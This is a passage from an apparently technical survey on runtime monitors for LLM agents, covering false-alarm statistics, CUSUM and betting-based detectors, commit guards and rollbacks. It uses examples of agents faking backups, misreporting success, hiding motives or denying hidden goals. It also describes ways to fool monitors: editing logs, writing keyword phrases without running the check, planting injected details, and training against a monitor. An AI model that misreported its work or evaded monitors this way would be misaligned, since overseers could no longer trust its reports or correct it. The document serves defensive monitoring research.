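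A monitor that reads logs after training is outside the theorem, because it doesn't choose between agents during training. But the same reasoning suggests that it could miss an evaluation simulator, which is an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would reach from the available evidence. If the monitor has the same evidence as the evaluator and draws the same conclusions, it will never disagree with the agent.

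A monitor with better evidence can still catch it. If the monitor tries to restore some records and fails, that result contradicts the agent's claim. The police trainees had the same kind of advantage over their suspects. To keep this advantage, a developer could use some records only for monitoring, not training, so that the agent doesn't learn to fit its answers to them.

### Which deceptions a monitor can catch

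A monitor's chance of detecting deception depends mainly on whether the deception conflicts with something the agent didn't write and can't change. The table shows how this applies to variations on the migration run.

| Deception | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| The agent says that the failed backup succeeded. | The error message in the log |
| It says that it compared the row counts. | The list of commands, which contains no comparison |
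| It creates an empty file and calls it a backup. | The command that created the file, or an attempt to restore from it |
| It tells the user that a backup exists and tells another agent that none does. | Both messages, if the monitor can read them |
| It reports that the migration is finished and leaves out the failed backup. | The log together with an instruction to report such problems |
| It says that it deleted the old table to save space, but had another reason. | Nothing, unless its notes or other actions reveal the reason |

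Contradictions between an agent's claims and its tool outputs or commands are the easiest to catch because the log records both. They also expose false reports of success. But they establish only that a claim is false, and an agent that honestly misremembers its work would produce the same contradictions. It is better evidence of deception when the agent tells the user that a task succeeded but tells another agent that it failed. Even then, the monitor has to rule out that the agent learned about the failure between the two messages.

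The agent must not be able to edit the log that the monitor relies on. Otherwise, it can remove the error message and the command that created the empty file. The monitor would then need a copy of the log that the agent can't edit, or would have to test the backup itself.

In the last case, the agent's account matches its commands and misstates only its motive. Shiromani and Richter's comparison of narration with commands also failed to catch this. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe a purer example of deception without contradiction. Two models deny having the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but one is lying, because its training gave it that goal. No comparison within those transcripts can tell the two models apart. The researchers' best probe used separate evidence, the models' internal activations, and distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC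 of 0.995.

If a model that denies having a hidden goal later acts on that goal, its log may contain a command that neither its task nor its stated reasons explain. Until then, a monitor has nothing to compare with the denial.

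## False alarms over long runs

Reading more of an agent's log gives a monitor more chances to find a mistake or a lie, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Even a check that is right almost every time can raise a false alarm in most long runs.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a run contains 200 claims, none of which contradict each other, and a judge compares every pair. There are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, so if the judge wrongly calls 0.1% of them contradictory, it raises about 20 false flags. With 400 claims it would raise about 80, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of claims.

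Comparing only claims about the same entity removes most of these pairs. If the 200 claims cover 40 entities with five claims each, every entity has ten pairs, for a total of 400, and the expected number of false flags falls from 20 to 0.4. The reduction is smaller when many claims concern the same entity. If 100 of the claims concern one database table, that table alone accounts for 4,950 pairs and about five expected false flags.

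The remaining pairs are also the hardest to judge. Two figures for free disk space look more like a contradiction than a disk figure and a time zone do, so the judge's error rate on the remaining pairs is probably above 0.1%. The filter will also remove a real contradiction if the agent uses two names for the same table.

A monitor that checks each step once makes far fewer comparisons, but its chance of raising a false alarm still grows with the length of the run. If every check has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in an error-free run is about 10% over 20 steps and about 63% over 200 steps (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Keeping that chance to 5% over 200 steps would require a false alarm rate of at most about 1 in 3,900 per step.

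Real checks aren't independent, because a judge that misreads one tool's output will probably misread it every time. Its false alarms therefore tend to fall on fewer runs, several at a time, though the average is still one per run.

The problem is worse when failures are rare. An earlier example had 50 failures in 1,000 runs and a monitor that flagged 10% of the sound runs. If that monitor caught 70% of the failures, it would raise 35 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms would be right. Catching every failure would raise that share to just 34%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 42%, and cutting the rate to 1% would raise it to 79%. If the monitor flagged 63% of sound runs, as in the 200-step example, only 5.5% of its alarms would be right, hardly better than the 5% expected from picking runs at random.

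### Accumulating small surprises

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait until the evidence builds up. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for this in 1954, now called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applies it to agents:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t measures how surprising step t is compared with ordinary steps, and κ is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at each step. On ordinary steps z_t averages zero, so subtracting κ keeps bringing the score back to zero.

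Suppose κ is 0.5 and the CUSUM monitor raises an alarm when its score passes 4. A single surprise of 3 lifts the score to 2.5, and five ordinary steps bring it back to zero. A smaller surprise of 1 that persists adds 0.5 at each step, so the score passes 4 at the ninth step. The robot monitor STAC also adds up small differences, but its score never falls. CUSUM's score falls back after isolated surprises, which matters more as runs get longer.

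The same forgetting makes CUSUM poorly suited to detecting a single decisive contradiction. The note "backup complete" is one surprising step followed by many ordinary ones, which lower the score. A monitor could keep adding to the score until the agent resolves the conflict, but the score would then measure how long the conflict had lasted rather than how strong the evidence for it was.

Dubey's monitor measures surprise instead of looking for contradictions. It turns each step into numbers that describe the agent's text, its uncertainty about its own words and its tool use. A small network predicts the numbers for the next step, and the surprise is the size of the prediction error. The monitor keeps a separate score for each kind of data and raises an alarm when any score passes the threshold.

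Dubey sets the threshold much as STAC does, using the highest score from each run known to be sound, so the chosen false-alarm rate applies to a whole run. That rate holds only if future sound runs resemble the recorded ones, including in length, since a longer run has more chances to reach a high score.

When Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen 2.5 7B and used it on Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged 75% of the sound runs and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Recalibrating it on Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. On a collection of 1,882 runs from another research group, the monitor ranked runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of sound runs. Most of those failures ended within three steps of the first error, too soon for the score to build up.

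### Contradictions that a program can calculate

Dubey also tested a much simpler approach on agents that had to calculate a total from tool results. One short program recalculated the total from the results the agent had received, and another checked whether the agent had made every call the task required.

| Method | Failures caught | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
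| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had designed the programs after looking at failures in these runs, so these results may overstate their accuracy. On 120 new runs, the unchanged programs still caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 sound runs. With only 64 sound runs, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4.6%.

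The programs need no labels or calibration, because a stated total that doesn't follow from the agent's own data is wrong whatever the correct answer is. But someone has to specify which total and which calls each task requires. The programs also can't detect a plausible but incorrect number from a tool, since the agent's total would agree with it.

Nearly half of the runs in the new set failed. If only 5% of runs failed and the behavioral monitor kept the rates shown in the table, 14% of its alarms would be correct.

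### A limit that holds for runs of any length

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, treat monitoring as a series of bets. At each step a set of rules either fires or doesn't. A rule might fire, for example, when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after every step:

new stake = old stake × e^(λX) / (1 − p + p·e^λ)

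X is 1 if the rules fired and 0 if they didn't. The reference level p is how often the rules may fire in a run that needs no help, and λ sets the size of each bet. If the chance of firing never exceeds p, the stake doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavorable games has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. Stopping a run when the stake reaches 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, whether the run has 50 steps or 500.

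In the test, λ was about 0.33 and the reference level p was 0.78, which is high because successful agents also often repeat themselves and hit errors. Each firing multiplied the stake by 1.065, and each step without one multiplied it by 0.768, so one such step canceled about four firings. If the rules fired at every step, the stake would reach 100 at step 73.

The 1% limit assumes that p is correct, but Chen and colleagues had to learn both p and the rules from recorded runs. Their full guarantee accounts for this by adding two assumptions. The first is that new successful runs are interchangeable with the successful runs in the training data, and new failed runs with the failed ones. The second is that leaving one run out of the training data makes little difference to the monitor's behavior.

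Unlike Dubey's threshold, this method needs labels for failures as well as successes. It also needs many successful runs for a tight guarantee, and the training data contained only 34. With that number, the simplest form of the paper's bound allows the monitor to stop more than 30% of successful runs, even if learning is perfectly stable.

The test used a coding agent built on a small model, Ministral 3 8B, and real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Of 120 test runs, 98 failed and 22 succeeded. The monitor stopped 29 of the failures (30%) and 3 of the successes (14%). With so few successes, the true false-positive rate could be from about 3% to 35%.

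Of the 32 runs that the monitor stopped, 91% would have failed, compared with 82% if it had stopped runs at random. If only 5% of runs failed and the detection rates stayed the same, only about 10% of the stops would be correct. The monitor was still useful for saving money, since it cut token use by 34%, though it also stopped three runs that would have produced successful fixes.

*E-valuator* (2025) uses a related test to turn any verifier's scores into alarms. It compares how likely the scores are in successful and unsuccessful runs, and includes a procedure to control the false-alarm rate when it must estimate those likelihoods from data.

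### When most test runs fail

High failure rates can make other monitors look better than they are. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds a finite-state machine, a map of which actions follow one another in recorded runs. Its monitor flags agents that keep repeating the same loops. On runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, a strict threshold caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms, and a loose one caught 85.2% with 86.4% precision.

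84.3% of the test runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 100%. The published rates imply 337 failures and 63 successes, so we can calculate how many successful runs each threshold flagged and what its precision would be if only 5% of runs failed.

| Loop threshold | Recall | Precision in the test | Sound runs flagged, of 63 | Precision if 5% of runs fail |
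|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 45 | 6% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 23 | 9% |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 6 | 18% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0 | Unclear |

The loosest threshold flagged 71% of the successful runs. The strictest flagged none, but 63 successful runs are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is zero. The data are also consistent with a rate of 4.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs failed, about 11% of the flagged runs would be real failures.

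Whether looping indicates failure also depends on the task. Failed SWE-agent runs looped about twice as often as successful ones, but on the web benchmark WebArena, successful runs looped more, probably because the agents were exploring.

### Alarms over missing records

A monitor can also raise a false alarm because the log is incomplete. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines five rules in temporal logic, such as one that requires an approval before any destructive action. It applies them to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text is planted in emails and other data to hijack an agent.

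The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The AgentDojo logs never record approvals, so the rules fired on every action of a risky type. In banking tasks, where payments are routine, they fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

These rules are meant to detect attacks rather than contradictions, but a contradiction monitor has the same weakness. Suppose the user in the migration run had phoned an engineer, who compared the row counts by hand. The agent's log would not show that comparison, so a monitor that required one before the deletion would raise a false alarm.

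### Alarms over harmless changes

Even with a complete log, a monitor must distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with commit guards, which check a database just before an agent's change takes effect. In one example, an agent decides to release a dataset that has passed validation. The release is still safe if an audit then updates the record, but not if a new validation fails. Both events change the record's version number, so a new version number alone doesn't show whether the release is still safe.

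The researchers tried three guards on 1,600 harmless changes of this kind.

| What makes the guard block the action | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|
| Anything in the database has changed | 100% |
| The record has a new version | 80% |
| A condition for a safe action no longer holds | 0% |

All three guards prevented every unsafe write that the listed conditions covered. Without a guard, 45.5% of writes in the test were unsafe. The third guard is clearly the best on these cases, but it let through all five unlisted hazards, such as a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete. The other two guards blocked three of the five.

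In the migration run, a guard that required a usable backup and matching row counts would ignore the harmless drop in free disk space.

### When the tool is wrong

Comparing an agent's claims with its tool results also produces false alarms when the tool is wrong. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026), agents used a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Models often ignored the wrong result without comment. In one case, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 carried on with 6. Depending on the model, agents silently corrected 10% to 85% of the wrong results whose effect could be traced. A monitor that treated the calculator's output as correct would have flagged these corrections as errors.

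In a second task, agents used a tool to look up the energies of molecules, which they couldn't work out themselves. They used the tool's wrong value in 681 of 702 traceable cases (97%). Because their claims agreed with the tool's output, comparing the two would not have revealed the errors. Most real tools fail less often than these did, so trusting the tool is usually a reasonable default, but a monitor should confirm an important result in a second way.

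Adeniji and colleagues also checked whether automatic labels matched people's reading of the same logs. One detector recorded verification whenever an agent repeated a calculation. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs (83%). However, the reviewer saw real verification in only six of the 81 runs, so a detector that never reported verification would have agreed on 75. Cohen's kappa was therefore only 0.29.

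In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector counted a repeated calculation as a check when it wasn't one, for example because the agent was stuck in a loop. Two other annotators, who couldn't see any labels, agreed with each other no better than the detector had agreed with the reviewer. For judgments like this, part of a monitor's apparent false-alarm rate may come from the people who score it.

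### Errors that the agent repairs

An alarm can be correct without needing anyone's attention. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run. Only one error in each run was critical, meaning the earliest one responsible for the failure. The table shows what happened to the other 331.

| Outcome | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent later repaired it | 205 | 61.9% |
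| It persisted to the end | 104 | 31.4% |
| It remained, but nothing depended on it | 22 | 6.6% |

In one example from the last group, an agent counted four search results as two but never used the number. A perfect error detector would flag all 381 errors, and 13% of those alarms would point to the critical error. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many errors successful agents make and repair.

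Waiting to see whether the agent repairs an error would remove more than half of these alarms. For driving models, waiting for an inconsistency to persist raised precision but lowered recall. Waiting is also unsafe before an action the agent can't undo, and it can waste a lot of work. *TRAJDEBUG* therefore still treats a repaired error as a possible cause of failure if the repair came only after more than half of the run.

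A monitor could similarly record a conflict silently when it first appears, then raise an alarm if the agent relies on the disputed claim, is about to do something irreversible, or has left the conflict unresolved for too long. In the migration run, it would record the backup conflict at step 7 and raise the alarm just before the deletion at step 58. Waiting has a drawback here too, because the agent could have made a new backup just as easily at step 8.

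### Re-checking before acting

How much time to spend on an alarm depends on how often the alarms are correct. If 27% are correct, a one-minute re-check is worthwhile when catching a real error saves more than about four minutes of work. An hour of an engineer's attention is worthwhile only when catching the error saves more than about four hours.

A re-check that takes little compute can also filter alarms before a person sees them. The earlier example had 35 correct and 95 false alarms. If a re-check confirms 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones, an average of 31.5 correct and 4.75 false alarms remain, so about 87% are correct. This works only if the re-check adds evidence, such as a listing of the backup folder, instead of repeating the first check's mistakes.

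As a judge in Dubey's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of sound cases. If a judge screened the alarms at those rates, about 80% of the remaining alarms would be right, but the share of all failures caught would fall from 70% to 38%.

### Rolling back and trying again

Once a re-check confirms the problem, the system can go back to an earlier step and let the agent continue from there. Dubey tried this on 55 runs with wrong answers, returning each agent to the last step where it gathered facts.

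| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The finding, including the values involved | 36% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |

After Dubey corrected for testing several options, only the last result was clearly better than a plain retry. Across all 120 runs, this response raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs, because the checks flagged none of them.

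Retrying did little when a tool was broken, since the agent fetched the same bad result again. Retrying and replanning also never completely removed the faulty state in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Rolling back the conversation can't restore a table the agent has deleted. After step 58, the useful response is to pause the agent and tell the user, who may be able to recover the table before something else overwrites the disk space.

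### When a response makes things worse

Correcting the agent's history after an alarm, so that it doesn't build on its old mistake, can backfire. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They saved 319 runs at a point after the agent had entered a wrong value, then had two models continue from there with different versions of the history.

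With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few values right. Accuracy fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, though the wrong one was still in place. Adding a note that described the error and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. The two edits differed in several ways besides whether they were true, such as whether the information appeared as a message from the user, so the experiment doesn't show exactly why one helped and the other hurt.

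A monitor without labels usually couldn't write the helpful note, because it doesn't know the correct value. In a further test, a note that identified only the wrong action and value had no clear effect. Naming the failed check did help Dubey's agents, probably because they could recalculate the total from results they already had. An alarm is therefore more likely to help if it gives the agent a way to find the right answer.

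In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they wrote to a database, and independently varied whether the log showed success or failure and whether the database contained the change. The table shows how often the two models then completed the task.

| The log reports | The change is in the database | The change is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 49% | 28% |
| Failure | 38% | 45% |

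If a monitor wrongly tells an agent that a step failed, the agent may repeat it (bottom left figure). In tasks where the step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. The failure message also included the claim that no data had changed, which probably encouraged this. A more cautious warning might do less harm. For example, "Check whether the backup exists" is safer than "the backup failed" because it doesn't mislead the agent if the alarm is wrong.

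The wording of a correct alarm also affects what the agent does next. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a guard blocked unsafe actions and sent the agent a notice. Four small models retried the blocked action 48.2% of the time when the notice mentioned only a new version and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. With current data, the share fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the notice also explained that a condition for the action had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. The guard would have blocked the second attempt too, but an alarm that doesn't control the action would not stop it.

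### Reviewers who stop looking

People get used to false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues made this point about repeated approval requests, and it should apply to a monitor's warnings too. If 73% of alarms are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one without reading it will be right 73% of the time. If the reviewer ignores a random half of the alarms, a monitor that catches 70% of failures will lead to action on only 35% of failures.

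The size of this effect for agent monitors is unclear, because the monitoring tests described here did not include reviewers who had to deal with the alarms. Kekatos and colleagues, for example, suggest using their rules to select runs for human review, but tested them only on recordings.

### Agents that learn to sound consistent

Developers could also weaken a monitor by training agents against it. The closest evidence is the forecaster that Paleka and colleagues adjusted, which became more consistent on one check without reliably becoming more accurate. None of the monitors described here was tested on an agent trained to evade it, so the false-alarm and detection rates above may not hold for one.

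Kekatos and colleagues did test a simpler kind of evasion. Some of their rules flagged an action if the log didn't show the source of its details, such as a payment's recipient. An attacker could plant a single line containing those details, which defeated the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The gap closed when the rules accepted the details only from the lookup that should have supplied them. This change didn't reduce detection or add false alarms.

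Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents that weren't trying to evade anything. When a guard relied on the version number the agent had written down, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of cases, mostly because some models copied the number incorrectly. No unsafe changes got through when the guard used the number the system had recorded. In the migration run, an agent could defeat a monitor that searches for the words "row counts match" just by writing them. It would have to run the comparison or tamper with the log to defeat a monitor that searches for the query and its result.
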